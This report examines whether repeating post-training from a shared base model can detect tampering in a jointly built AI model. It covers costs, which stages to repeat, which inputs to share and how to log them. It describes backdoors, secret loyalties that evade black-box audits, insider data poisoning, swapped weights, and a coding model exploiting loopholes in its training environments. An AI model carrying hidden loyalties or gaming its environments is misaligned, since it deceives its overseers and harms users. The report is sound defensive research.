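# Repeating post-training from a shared base model as a check for tampering

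## Post-training and the proposal to repeat it

Repeating post-training is a proposed check for secret alterations in an AI model that several parties have built together. Developers train a large language model in two phases. Pretraining, which has usually taken most of the computing power, gives the network its general command of language and facts. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that follows instructions. When several states train a model jointly, people from all of them handle its data, code and weights (the billions of numbers that determine what it does), and each state may fear that another's insiders have secretly changed something. Nobody can determine this by reading the weights. A state that lacks the resources to repeat the whole training may still be able to repeat post-training. Under the proposal, it would separately post-train the shared pretrained network and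 compare the result with the project's own model.

The project's post-training is called the official run, and it produces the official model. The other party's post-training is called the second run, and it produces the second model. If the two models behave differently in a way that chance does not explain, someone needs to account for the difference.

### From the base model to the finished one

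During pretraining, the network processes an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word). After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens more probable. The resulting network, called the base model, continues text and has no particular tendency to answer the user.

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes next. Its data are prompts paired with good replies. Training still raises the probability of each next token, but the tokens now come from replies worth imitating, so the model learns to answer prompts. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reuses the published recipe of Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The mixture has 2.1 million examples, including about 302,000 chat conversations, 228,000 examples of tool use, 186,000 Python exercises, and one component with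 69 examples.

Preference optimization uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has marked one reply as better. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a separate reward model on the pairs to score replies, then adjust the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. Both methods favor whole replies over their alternatives, and they mostly shape the model's manner, including its tone, length, layout, and how warm or blunt it is. The Olmo 3 recipe uses about 150,000 pairs.

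*Olmo 3* (2025) places reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards after preference tuning. This stage needs problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or code. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and the update makes the tokens of the successful ones more likely. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of training-data detection, re-ran this stage with eight attempts per problem. The training method scores each attempt against the others in its group, so the model learns nothing from a problem on which all eight do equally well or badly. This stage shapes reasoning and problem-solving, and unlike in the other stages, the model writes much of its own training material during training.

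Safety training uses the same update rules as the other stages of post-training. Developers include refusals of dangerous requests among the examples to imitate, mark the harmless reply in a pair as preferred, or reward harmless replies during reinforcement learning. This report treats safety training as a separate stage because its data often come from different people and serve a different purpose.

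A single request shows the combined effect. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how the base model Llama 3.1 405B and Tülu 3 405B, a finished model post-trained from that base, respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both name George W. Bush, so the fact was already in the base model. The base model then runs on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, a convention on plant varieties and some facts about the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 answers in a full sentence, adds the dates of Bush's two terms and stops. Lambert attributes the question-and-answer form to supervised fine-tuning and the polish to preference training. The effect of the verifiable-reward stage would be clearer on an algebra problem, and that of safety training on a request for something dangerous.

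That last point supports what Lambert calls the elicitation view, on which post-training draws out abilities the model gained in pretraining. He thinks this view fits light post-training better than the heavy reinforcement learning of current frontier models. Even so, models post-trained from the same base can differ a great deal. When the Allen Institute released a second version of a small model called OLMoE, with new post-training and most of the pretraining unchanged, its average on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48. Lambert adds that a few thousand fine-tuning examples can change a model substantially, which an insider can exploit as well as an honest developer can.

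### Tampering, backdoors and secret loyalties

Tampering here means a secret or unauthorized change to a model's weights, its training data, or the code and machines that train it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, defines the integrity of an AI system as freedom from such changes. A policy that the project has openly adopted is not tampering, even if a member strongly dislikes it.

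Some tampering just makes a model worse, and performance tests have a fair chance of detecting it. Banerjee and Aarne are also not very worried about uniform political bias, which anyone can find by asking enough political questions. A backdoor, which is a hidden behavior trained into the model, is harder to find because it stays dormant until a particular input, called the trigger, activates it. The trigger may be a meaningless string, an innocent-looking phrase or a sign that the model is working inside a particular government's software.

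A secret loyalty is a concealed disposition to advance a particular actor's interests. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, call that actor the principal and give a hostile state and an executive at an AI company as examples. A loyalty may depend on a trigger. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) distinguishes models that pursue the hidden goal only after a password from models that pursue it all the time. The second kind is more ambitious because the model has to judge for itself when to act, and Banerjee and Aarne doubt that current models have the situational awareness to do this.

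*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, puts company leaders and state actors at the top of its list of who could install a secret loyalty. Senior executives can reach the training systems and bypass the monitoring. The essay predicts that states will have placed covert insiders in the leading companies by the time AI systems can do AI research. Banerjee and Aarne rank states as the most likely attackers and insiders as moderately likely, and they also include the junior engineers who handle data and weights every day. These assessments rest on judgments about motive and access rather than on records of caught offenders. A joint project, though, gives several governments legitimate access of the kind the essay expects them to obtain covertly.

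There are also reasons to expect tampering during post-training, the stage that the second run repeats. An outsider can poison pretraining data by posting text on the public web, but has little control over whether it passes the developers' filters. Most post-training data are private, so Banerjee and Aarne conclude that poisoning them generally takes an insider, who can also study the filters beforehand. According to *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a loyalty inserted near the end of training is the most likely to last, because little training follows that might weaken it. An attacker could also leave the training data alone and replace the finished weights with a doctored set, in which case investigators could still compare the official model with the second one.

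In January 2026 Forethought guessed that tests of a model's outward behavior could probably catch a secret loyalty. An experiment published in May casts doubt on this. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained a loyalty to one politician into three sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5-Instruct, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. The model was to encourage violence or sabotage when a user held extreme views that would benefit this politician if acted on. The 60,237 training conversations included near misses in which the model refused, either because a similar user lacked such views or because the views involved a different politician. Training also penalized any drift from the original model on everyday conversation.

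The loyalty appeared in about 70% of new conversations that met its condition, in at most 2.5% of those that didn't, and in at most 1% of those about another politician. In everyday conversation, the altered models' word probabilities stayed almost identical to the originals' (KL divergence below 0.006 nats).

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models with five techniques that need only prompts and replies, such as direct questioning and writing the opening of the model's answer for it. When auditors did not know the principal, none of the techniques detected the loyalty in any model, even if the auditors were told what kind of user triggered it. When they knew the politician's name, the highest detection rate was 17%, for direct questioning of the 7-billion model. Without the name, an automated auditing agent called Petri gave the altered models scores close to those of the untouched ones.

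Each technique had only 30 replies per model and level of knowledge, and zero in 30 is compatible with a true rate of nearly one in ten. The loyalty was also somewhat unreliable, appearing in only 40 to 50% of the audits even when Petri had been told everything. Some of the negative results may therefore have occurred because the model didn't act on its loyalty, and a better-equipped attacker could presumably make the loyalty more reliable. The largest model was far below frontier size, and the researchers didn't examine the networks' internals, where simple probes have exposed some backdoors in earlier work.

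Lamerton and Roger's results are awkward for the proposal to run post-training a second time, because they already had clean models and put them through the same audits. Comparison with a clean model reveals a hidden behavior only if some prompt brings it out. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* is more hopeful about finding the right prompts, since it counts only about 25 high-priority principals, or 500 to 2,000 with every relevant insider included, and an auditor could test them one by one. But the auditor would have to try each name with each condition that might activate the loyalty. Lamerton and Roger consider that kind of brute-force search prohibitively expensive for even a moderately broad set. Their audits also had only modest success when the auditor knew the principal's name, which suggests that listing the names is the easier half of the problem.

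Inspecting the training data went better. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated how worrying each conversation looked in samples of 100. When one in eight conversations was poisoned, five of the seven with the highest rating were poisoned. When one in 32 was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating was. Lamerton and Roger call this reliable, which is generous given such small counts, and they concede that subtler poisoning might go undetected.

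### Exact replay and re-run

Repeating a training run can mean either of two procedures. An exact replay feeds every recorded input through the same computation in the same order, with the aim of producing bit-for-bit identical weights. A re-run post-trains the same base model again and is not expected to produce matching weights.

Matching weights are hard to get even when the recipe is followed honestly, partly because training is deliberately random. Developers control this randomness with a seed, a number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the order of the training examples. The other cause is rounding. Computers round as they add, so the grouping of a sum affects its result. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds back to 1000, and adding another 4 leaves it there, while adding the two 4s first gives 1008, which rounds to 1010. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in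 *OPEN-1B*, explain that chips split long sums into parallel pieces in ways that vary with the hardware, and that one seed can produce different random numbers on different machines. These small differences then affect every later step. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports post-training runs that were not bit-identical even though they shared a base model, a scheme for dividing the work among chips, and a seed, which controlled only the order of the data.

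Engineers can remove these differences, but doing so slows the computation. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a system for checking outsourced fine-tuning, replayed 2,100 training steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights and matched every step bit for bit. *OVIG* (2026) tolerates some numerical drift and compares the gradients, the adjustments computed at each step, to distinguish drift from malicious deviation. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that open-source developers have also made reinforcement learning fully reproducible, although it looks like the hardest stage to replay because the model trains on its own sampled attempts.

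A successful replay proves that the recorded inputs produce the official weights. A replay would therefore expose swapped weights or an unrecorded batch of training data, but it would reproduce any tampering that is in the recorded inputs. A re-run cannot offer the same proof because the weights differ between runs even without tampering, so the two models have to be compared by their behavior. However, in a re-run the second party may replace some or all of the official data, labels and code with its own. How much it replaces largely determines which kinds of tampering it might detect.

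No laboratory or state seems to have published a post-training re-run as a check for tampering. Searches of research preprints in late 2026 found none, though they could have missed a report on a company's own site or in the press. The closest published case is Open-1B, a model of about 1.6 billion weights from the company Gensyn, but it involves exact replay of pretraining, not post-training. Donaghy and colleagues released the pretraining data, the code and intermediate copies of the weights so that outsiders can each recompute single steps on ordinary hardware and together cover the whole run. They give undisclosed data and backdoors as reasons for doing this.

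Researchers have re-run post-training for other purposes. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) started with OLMo 2 1B after about four trillion tokens of pretraining and repeated the later stages using the Allen Institute's published data and settings. These stages included supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and two rounds of reinforcement learning. *WildTrace* did the equivalent with the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3. Both studies examined whether one can tell which texts a model has trained on. Outsiders can evidently repeat post-training for models of this size when the developer has published everything, but a project among mutually suspicious states may be slow to publish that much.

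## What repeating post-training costs

The case for repeating only post-training depends on post-training taking far less computing power than pretraining. That was a safe assumption at the end of 2024. Since then, developers have expanded reinforcement learning so much that post-training at least one commercial model took more computing power than pretraining its base model.

### Post-training's share of computing power

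Developers usually measure training compute in GPU-hours, each of which is one hour of work by one processor. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave an unusually complete account in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Pretraining took 2,664,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chip, and extending the length of text the model can handle took another 119,000. Post-training took 5,000, about 0.2% of the total. At the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed, the whole run cost $5.6 million and post-training cost $10,000, so almost any government could afford to repeat the post-training.

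The figure of 5,000 GPU-hours is so low partly because DeepSeek trained V3 to imitate the reasoning of a model from its R1 series and did not count that model's own training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek ran 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours to train a first version, R1-Zero, and for about 80 hours to train R1 itself. Creating fine-tuning data took another 5,000 GPU-hours. The total is roughly 147,000 GPU-hours, nearly 30 times V3's post-training. R1 and V3 share a base model, so repeating post-training from that base would have taken 0.2% of the GPU-hours used to train the base if a state wanted to check V3, or about 5% if it wanted to check R1.

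The share had grown again by the end of 2025. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the post-training budget for DeepSeek's next major model was more than 10% of the pretraining cost, but this time gives no GPU-hours. V3.2 also went through further pretraining on about 944 billion tokens before post-training, and it is unclear whether the percentage accounts for this.

The Allen Institute's *Olmo 3* reports about 47 days of pretraining and 9 days of post-training for the 32-billion-weight reasoning model on a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips, so post-training took 16% of the total time. Post-training's share of GPU-hours is harder to work out because several jobs used only part of the cluster. After the release, the team continued its best reinforcement learning run for 21 more days on 224 chips to produce Olmo 3.1. This extension alone used about 113,000 GPU-hours, equal to 11% of the roughly 1.04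 million that the published run times imply for the base model.

The highest ratio comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor. According to its announcement *Introducing Composer 1.5* (February 2026), Cursor scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold on the same pretrained model as before, and post-training used more compute than pretraining that model had. The announcement neither names the base model nor gives absolute figures. A small base would make the ratio less striking, but a state that had budgeted for 0.2% would still have badly underestimated the compute it needed.

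A later figure is larger but covers more than post-training. In May 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributed 85% of the new model's compute to "additional training and RL" on top of Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot. If the other 15% is Moonshot's share, Cursor used nearly six times as much compute as Moonshot. But the 85% includes continued pretraining, which is more next-token prediction on a large body of text. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers the previous version built from the same Kimi checkpoint, treats continued pretraining on mostly code as a separate phase before reinforcement learning. Cursor has not said how much of the 85% went to each phase. For Composer 1.5, Cursor compared post-training with pretraining, while for Composer 2.5 it compared all of its own training with all of Moonshot's.

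The same ambiguity could arise in a joint project. If the partners use the network after continued pretraining as the shared base, the second party repeats less training and pays less, but any tampering during continued pretraining will be in both models. The partners should agree on the exact checkpoint before anyone estimates a budget.

None of these figures comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the ratio of post-training cost to pretraining cost for frontier models is uncertain. On this evidence, 10 to 20% seems a reasonable first guess for a general assistant. If the model was trained mainly to carry out long tasks by itself, a second party repeating the post-training should be prepared for it to cost as much as pretraining.

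### Why reinforcement learning changed the ratio

In supervised fine-tuning, every token of the reply is available in advance, so the chips can process the whole reply at once. In reinforcement learning, the model must first generate its attempts, which takes another pass through the network for each new token. Tasks that involve tools also require fetching web pages or running test programs. The training program can score the attempts and update the weights only after these steps are finished. The old attempts then come from a slightly outdated model, so the updated model has to generate new ones for later updates.

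*Glasseek* (2026), a recipe for training agents that answer questions by searching, gives a small example. Supervised fine-tuning of a model with 9 billion weights took about 240 GPU-hours, and reinforcement learning then took about 1,536 GPU-hours for only 100 updates. Each update used 16 questions with eight attempts at each, so the 100 updates required 12,800 attempts, averaging seven GPU-minutes each.

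*MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (2026) reports that each reinforcement learning update to DeepSeek-V3.2, a large model, took about 50 minutes on 512 AI processors, or 427 processor-hours. Twelve such updates use about as many processor-hours as all of V3's post-training, and DeepSeek trained V3.2 for thousands of updates. The processors and settings differ, so the comparison holds only to an order of magnitude.

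Attempts have also become longer as developers train models to act as agents. Cursor reports that a single attempt at a coding task can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Its engineers reduce idle time by having some machines generate attempts while others update the weights, but this doesn't remove the work of generating them.

Some developers also run reinforcement learning several times for one released model. For V3.2, DeepSeek trained separate specialists in six fields, including mathematics, programming and agentic search, each with large-scale reinforcement learning. The specialists then generated training data for the final model, which also went through reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes more than ten teacher models. The final model generates its own replies, and training moves its token probabilities toward those of the relevant teacher. A second party repeating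 this post-training would have to retrain every specialist before starting on the final model.

These comparisons also depend on whether compute is measured in arithmetic operations or GPU-hours. Chips do less useful arithmetic per hour when a model is generating text, as it does in reinforcement learning, than when it is processing existing text. To estimate training costs, Denain and Wu (2026) assume in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that chips run at 15 to 35% of their theoretical speed in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning, they assume 5 to 20% in the main text and 1 to 10% in the appendix. Suppose that post-training consists of reinforcement learning and accounts for 10% of a model's total arithmetic, and that chips run at 10% of their theoretical speed in that stage and 25% in pretraining. Post-training would then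 account for about 22% of the GPU-hours. A second party pays for GPU-hours, so a share that a developer quotes in arithmetic operations will make the check look cheaper than it is.

### Costs that GPU-hours leave out

Published GPU-hours often cover only the run that produced the released model. DeepSeek's V3 figures, for example, exclude earlier research and trial experiments. The nine days for Olmo 3 include some of this work, because the team ran each stage several times to find good settings. For supervised fine-tuning, it tried four learning rates, which control how far each update moves the weights. Each run used 256 GPUs for 36 hours, or about 9,200 GPU-hours, and the four runs took about 36,900 in total.

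The second party may be able to avoid most of that search. *Olmo 3* says the experiments were needed to find the best settings for a given base model, and the second party starts from the same base model. If the project shares its settings, the second party can reuse them in a run on the official data. A party that writes its own data or recipe may need to do its own search.

Company accounts show how much developers spend on exploration. Denain and Wu, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, estimate that final training runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. Their estimates for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, are 22.6% and 12.3% over roughly the following year. These percentages indicate how much a partner saves when the project tells it what worked. They can't be used as a multiplier for the cost of a second run, because they also cover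 pretraining, have wide margins of error, and include research on models that the companies never released.

Equipment failures add to the cost. The Olmo team lost at least one of its five days of reinforcement learning to instability. Its preference optimization took several days because the cluster kept failing, although a full set of trial runs needed about 18 hours.

Reinforcement learning also needs environments, the software in which the model attempts its tasks and the programs that check the results. DeepSeek generated more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts for V3.2. For V4 it built a platform on which one cluster runs hundreds of thousands of isolated environments at once. The environments use ordinary processors and memory, which a count of GPU-hours doesn't include.

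Someone also has to watch for loopholes in the environments. Cursor asked Composer 2.5 to rebuild features that had been deleted from a program, and the model once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another task, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Engineers caught both with monitoring tools. A second party that builds its own environments will have to find the loopholes in them, which requires skilled staff more than chips.

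If the second party doesn't want to rely on the project's human labels, it also has to pay for its own. Training a reward model traditionally takes many labels, but DeepSeek says V4 needed only a small set because the model itself grades replies against written criteria. This should make independent labels cheaper, although the second party would still have to write or approve the criteria.

Evaluation takes more computing power in post-training than one might expect. After each stage, developers test the candidate models to choose which one to continue with, and reasoning models write long answers to the tests. After Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning, evaluation and the other work of choosing a checkpoint took about 12 hours. The second party must then pay to compare its model with the official one. A sound statistical test will probably require more than one re-run, which multiplies most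 of these costs.

A state with a small computing budget may also lack a large enough cluster. *MoE Proxy Models* reports that training V3.2 required at least 512 processors in its setup. Removing many of the model's experts, which are subnetworks that each handle only some of the tokens, reduced this to 64. An update of the reduced model took 12 minutes and used about one thirty-third of the processor-hours needed for the full model. The reduced model would help a second party find faults in its training code before an expensive run, but it could not replace the second model, because differences from the official model could come from the missing experts.

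### Which stages to repeat

The second party can lower the cost by repeating fewer stages. It could repeat all of post-training, everything except large-scale reinforcement learning, or only safety training.

Repeating all of post-training costs the full 10 to 20%, or much more for a model like Composer 1.5. It is the only one of the three options that tests every post-training stage, and it yields a finished model that the second party can compare directly with the official one. It does not check for tampering in the base model or in anything the second party takes over from the project.

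Leaving out large-scale reinforcement learning saves most of the cost of repeating post-training. For the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3, one run of supervised fine-tuning and one of preference optimization take at most about 10,400 GPU-hours. At $2 per hour, that is about $21,000, or 1% of the cost of the base model. The second party should compare its result with the official checkpoint saved just before reinforcement learning, because a comparison with the finished model would mainly reveal skills that the second model never learned.

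This scope leaves a large gap because reinforcement learning can change much more than problem-solving. Cursor rewarded Composer 2 for its communication and coding style during that stage, and the *Composer 2 Technical Report* says the team occasionally added new behavior rewards during training. An insider with the same access could add a malicious reward. Someone would also have to confirm that the official reinforcement learning started from the saved checkpoint and produced the released weights. An exact replay of that stage could confirm both, but it would add back most of the cost the second party had hoped to avoid, and it would reproduce any malicious reward.

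A second party could obtain a capable model more cheaply by fine-tuning on the output of the project's specialist models, which would let it skip the expensive stage. In *DeepSeek-V3.2*, models fine-tuned on specialists' output performed only slightly worse than the specialists, even before further reinforcement learning. But the second party would then depend on teacher models that the project's insiders had trained, so the check would lose much of its independence.

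Repeating only the safety training is probably the cheapest option, although none of these developers reports its cost separately. The second party would start from the official model as it was just before safety training. The repeat could then detect tampering by an insider who had, for example, altered the safety data so that the model complied with dangerous requests from one group. A loyalty introduced at any earlier stage would be in both models, so comparing them would not reveal it.

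This scope isn't available for some models. DeepSeek merged reasoning, agent and human-alignment training into a single reinforcement learning stage for V3.2, partly because training in separate stages tends to make a model forget what it learned earlier. For such a model, the second party would have to repeat the merged stage or invent a separate safety stage, and inventing one would make the two models differ for reasons unrelated to tampering.

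Where the cost of reinforcement learning is modest, the second party should repeat all of post-training, because repeating only some stages saves little compared with what it leaves unchecked. Where reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, a state that can't afford to repeat the whole training probably can't afford to repeat post-training either. It could still repeat the stages before reinforcement learning, but the rewards and environments used in reinforcement learning would need separate scrutiny. Repeating only safety training is a poor choice if the main fear is a secret loyalty, because an insider can install one at any other stage.

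## Deciding what the second run shares with the first

Once the second party has chosen which stages to repeat, it has to decide which of the project's inputs to reuse. Everything except the base model, from the training prompts to the code, can come from either the project or the second party. The choice affects which tampering the comparison could reveal and how similar the two models should be if nobody has tampered with either.

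### Exact replay and the three kinds of re-run

An exact replay reuses everything. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) calls the record needed for this a training transcript, which contains the training data in order, metadata describing how the training ran, and the saved checkpoints. The three kinds of re-run share progressively less with the first run.

A same-data re-run uses the official data, graders, environments, code and settings with new seeds. The new seeds change the order of the examples. They also change which attempts the model samples during reinforcement learning, and therefore the text it trains on. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* comes close to this design. The researchers post-trained each of 75 small base models at least twice with a recipe based on Tülu 3's, changing only the order of the examples and stopping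 before reinforcement learning.

In a same-specification re-run, the two parties share a written description of the desired behavior. It might cover which requests the model should refuse, how it should handle contested political questions and how long its answers should be. The second party then collects its own prompts, replies and preference labels, and builds its own graders, environments and code.

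In an own-specification re-run, the second party also writes its own description, so the two runs share only the base weights. Such models can differ widely, as the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 models do. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what post-training changes inside a model, follows three lines of post-training from the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 base: a reasoning model called Think, a conversational model called Instruct, and RL-Zero, which skips supervised fine-tuning. According to *Olmo 3*, Think scored 70.7 on the developers' safety tests and Instruct scored 87.6. On a 2025 mathematics competition, Think scored 64.6 and Instruct 32.5. The developers wanted these models to differ, so two states that each specified a general assistant should expect smaller gaps.

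| Input | Exact replay | Same-data | Same-specification | Own-specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | project's | project's | project's | project's |
| Behavior specification | project's | project's | project's | own |
| Prompts and responses | project's | project's | own | own |
| Preference labels | project's | project's | own | own |
| Reward models and graders | project's | project's | own | own |
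| Task environments | project's | project's | own | own |
| Code and hyperparameters | project's | project's | own | own |
| Seeds | project's | own | own | own |

### Independence and comparability

Each input the second party replaces removes one way for tampering to reach both models. If an insider has slipped poisoned conversations into the fine-tuning data, a same-data re-run will probably reproduce their effect, while a same-specification re-run avoids them by using new data. But replacing the data also changes the model's tone, refusals and much else even without tampering, which makes the effect of tampering harder to distinguish.

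A more independent second run isn't always a better check, as some invented figures show. Suppose tampering raises the rate of some behavior by 5 percentage points on a group of prompts, where two clean models typically differ by 1 point for same-data runs and 8 points for same-specification runs. If the insider altered the finished weights, a same-data re-run would easily reveal the 5-point effect, while a same-specification re-run would probably miss it. If the insider poisoned the fine-tuning data, a same-data re-run would use the same poisoned data and reveal nothing. A same-specification re-run would avoid that data, but the 5-point effect would still be hard to distinguish from the 8-point difference typical of clean models.

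The second run can replace some inputs and still be closely comparable to the first. For mathematics problems, Olmo 3's training program normalizes the model's answer and compares it with a reference answer using SymPy, an algebra library. A second party that wrote its own checker should get nearly the same verdicts without depending on the project's checking code. Replacing the model that grades open-ended conversation is more likely to make the runs less comparable, because two competent graders can reasonably disagree about which reply is better.

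Replacing the training code may also make fairly little difference to the model's behavior. The Olmo team repeated the reinforcement learning of its 7-billion-weight reasoning model on new infrastructure, which also changed some details of the algorithm. *Olmo 3* reports similar performance after 6 days of training instead of about 15. But models with similar benchmark scores can still differ on individual prompts, so this is only weak evidence that the two models behaved alike.

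The second party can therefore decide separately for each input whether to reuse or replace it. *Identically Trained Language Models* includes such a variant, which replaces Tülu 3's safety data in supervised fine-tuning with an equal number of rows from other public sources and leaves preference optimization unchanged. A party that wants to limit innocent differences could begin by replacing the code and the rule-based checkers. If it can replace only one more input, the fine-tuning data seem the best candidate, since many people handle them and a small number of examples can change a model's behavior. A party that can afford two complete runs should consider one same-data re-run and one same-specification re-run, because they can detect different attacks.

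### Copying and replacing the Olmo 3 recipe

Olmo 3 Think, a model with 32 billion weights, illustrates the work involved. Its supervised fine-tuning data contain about 2.25 million examples. The developers took most of the prompts from public collections, and other models wrote most of the replies. QwQ-32B wrote many of those for mathematics and code, and DeepSeek R1 wrote those for conversation and safety. A second party would download this dataset for a same-data re-run, but for a same-specification re-run it would collect other prompts and have different models or people answer them.

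The second run could also share only part of the first run's data. The Olmo team reused the safety prompts from Tülu 3 but generated new replies. Safety examples make up about 86,000 of the 2.25 million, or under 4%, so a second party could replace all of them with modest effort. That would help against an insider who had altered the refusals, but not against one who had hidden a backdoor among the programming exercises.

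Filters are inputs as well. *Olmo 3* describes removing examples with incomplete reasoning, repetition, mentions of other developers, too many Chinese characters, or reasoning that reflected Chinese political values. In a project with China as a partner, filtering for political values would be a political decision. The partners would have to settle it in the specification, or two honest teams could filter differently and produce models that disagree on the topics that most worry the partners.

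For preference optimization, the team used 200,000 prompts. A large model, Qwen3 32B, wrote the preferred replies, and a tiny one, Qwen3 0.6B, wrote the rejected replies. No person or model judged the pairs individually. The second party could generate new pairs with the same two models, which would remove any tampering with the stored pairs but keep any flaw that came from the Qwen models. Using models from another developer would remove both.

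Reinforcement learning used about 105,000 prompts. Besides the mathematics checker, the recipe uses test programs to check code, functions to check whether replies obey explicit instructions, and Qwen3 32B to judge conversation. The second party could rewrite the checkers in a few weeks, but they rely on reference answers and test cases, and other models wrote many of the test cases. An insider could alter the reference answers or test cases without changing the checkers.

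Some of the data also depend on earlier versions of the model. After preference optimization, the developers had the 7-billion-weight model attempt each problem eight times, and they removed problems it solved more than 62.5% of the time. They then used the filtered set as the starting point for the larger model. The second party can reuse that set, which makes its run depend on an official model, or it can repeat the filtering with its own checkpoint and get somewhat different problems. Olmo 3 Instruct depends more deeply on an earlier model, because its supervised fine-tuning began from the fine-tuned Think model instead of the base. Anyone repeating Instruct from the base would first have to repeat Think's supervised fine-tuning.

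The specification might take the longest to write. *Olmo 3* states general aims such as brevity and good use of tools, but the choice of datasets, filters and graders determines much of the model's behavior. Another team could not reproduce that behavior from the stated aims alone.

### What resists copying

Human judgment is hard to reproduce even when the instructions are identical. For *Identically Trained Language Models*, two of the authors independently marked whether each of 1,200 replies was a refusal. Their agreement was 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Judging which of two acceptable replies is better is presumably harder than spotting a refusal. A same-data re-run avoids this problem by reusing the official labels. Before training starts in a same-specification re-run, both teams should label a common sample of replies to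 measure how much their raters disagree.

People also make decisions that never appear in a dataset. The Olmo team chose among its checkpoints partly with "vibe tests", informal questions that give a sense of how a model behaves. The final fine-tuned Think model was a weighted average of two checkpoints trained at different learning rates. A second party can copy the learning rates and the weights in the average, but its staff may prefer a different checkpoint. An insider who helps choose the official checkpoint also has some influence over the model without altering any data.

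Live tools cause a different problem. Cursor trains Composer 2 in environments that imitate real sessions in its code editor, with tools that include web search. If the second party repeats this training months later, the same search may return different pages. Recording the official run's searches would help little, because the second model will soon search for something else. The project could instead make a fixed copy of the searchable pages before the official run and use it in both runs, though the models would then learn to search a somewhat outdated web.

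Supervised fine-tuning on tool use is easier to copy because the data are finished records of a model working with tools. Olmo 3 Instruct's data include about 22,600 records of agents searching scientific literature and 6,600 of agents searching the web, made with OpenAI models. They also include 200,000 records in which a language model simulated the tools' responses. A second run on the same data can use all of these records unchanged. Anyone making new records would need similar agents and services, which the companies that run them may have changed or withdrawn.

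Access also matters when the grader is itself a model. The judge for Olmo 3 Think was Qwen3 32B, whose weights are public, so a second party can run an exact copy. But GPT-4.1 judged part of Instruct's preference data, and outsiders can use it only through OpenAI's service. Changing the judge can also change how the trained model writes. According to *Olmo 3*, model judges tend to favor longer replies, so for conversational data the team limited the length difference between the two replies in a pair to 100 tokens. A second party whose judge has a stronger length bias, or who omits the limit, could easily end up with a model that writes longer replies.

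In reinforcement learning, timing also affects the data. In both the Olmo 3 and Composer 2 systems, the machines that generate attempts can receive new weights partway through an attempt, so small changes in machine speed alter what the model writes and learns from, even with identical seeds. Engineers may also intervene. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* mentions that the model began leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments, one of the habits the team watched for when deciding whether to add rewards during training. The second model may develop different bad habits, so copying every official intervention at the same step would make little sense. Its engineers need a rule for when to intervene instead.

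### Setting up the second run

Before the official post-training begins, the partners should agree on the exact base weights and compute a cryptographic hash of the file, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one bit. Each partner keeps the hash and checks it before loading the weights. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of how models respond to different varieties of a language, records a snapshot hash for every open checkpoint it uses, including those saved after individual post-training stages. The project should do the same so that the partners can compare models stage by stage and confirm that the model in service is the one they tested.

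Retraining a base model on the same pretraining data would not adequately replace sharing the weights. *Identically Trained Language Models* found that models built on separate pretraining runs differ noticeably in which jailbreaks work on them, even when the runs use the same seed.

The project should next list every input in the table above, along with the filters, the teacher models and any intermediate checkpoint used to select data. It should hash each item as it enters training and add it to a log that every partner holds and nobody can rewrite. The strongest defense considered in Forethought's January research note combines tamper-proof tracking of all training data with audits and protection against swapped weights. The note's author suspected that frontier companies were then running only the audits, but thought they would more likely than not adopt all three before data poisoning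 could become catastrophic.

The check depends on this log. Without it, an insider could poison the official data and give the second party the same poisoned copy, and nobody could tell when the data were poisoned. The insider might also remove the poisoned examples from the second party's copy. The two models would then differ, which is useful, but the project could blame careless record-keeping. An honest project with careless records would look just as suspicious. A reliable log establishes what the official run was supposed to use, though it doesn't prove that the data are clean. Forethought also suggests extra caution with data created midway through training. An attacker with access to the partly trained model might design harmless-looking examples that change it in a chosen direction.

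Someone still has to confirm that the logged inputs produced the official model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) splits this into two questions, whether running the declared work really gives the claimed result and whether anyone could feasibly have produced the declaration without doing the work. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes saving snapshots of the weights during training, then rerunning only selected segments between snapshots. It also warns that a developer might construct a false transcript that leads to the same weights. Logging the data before they are used makes this harder, because the insider cannot invent the record afterwards.

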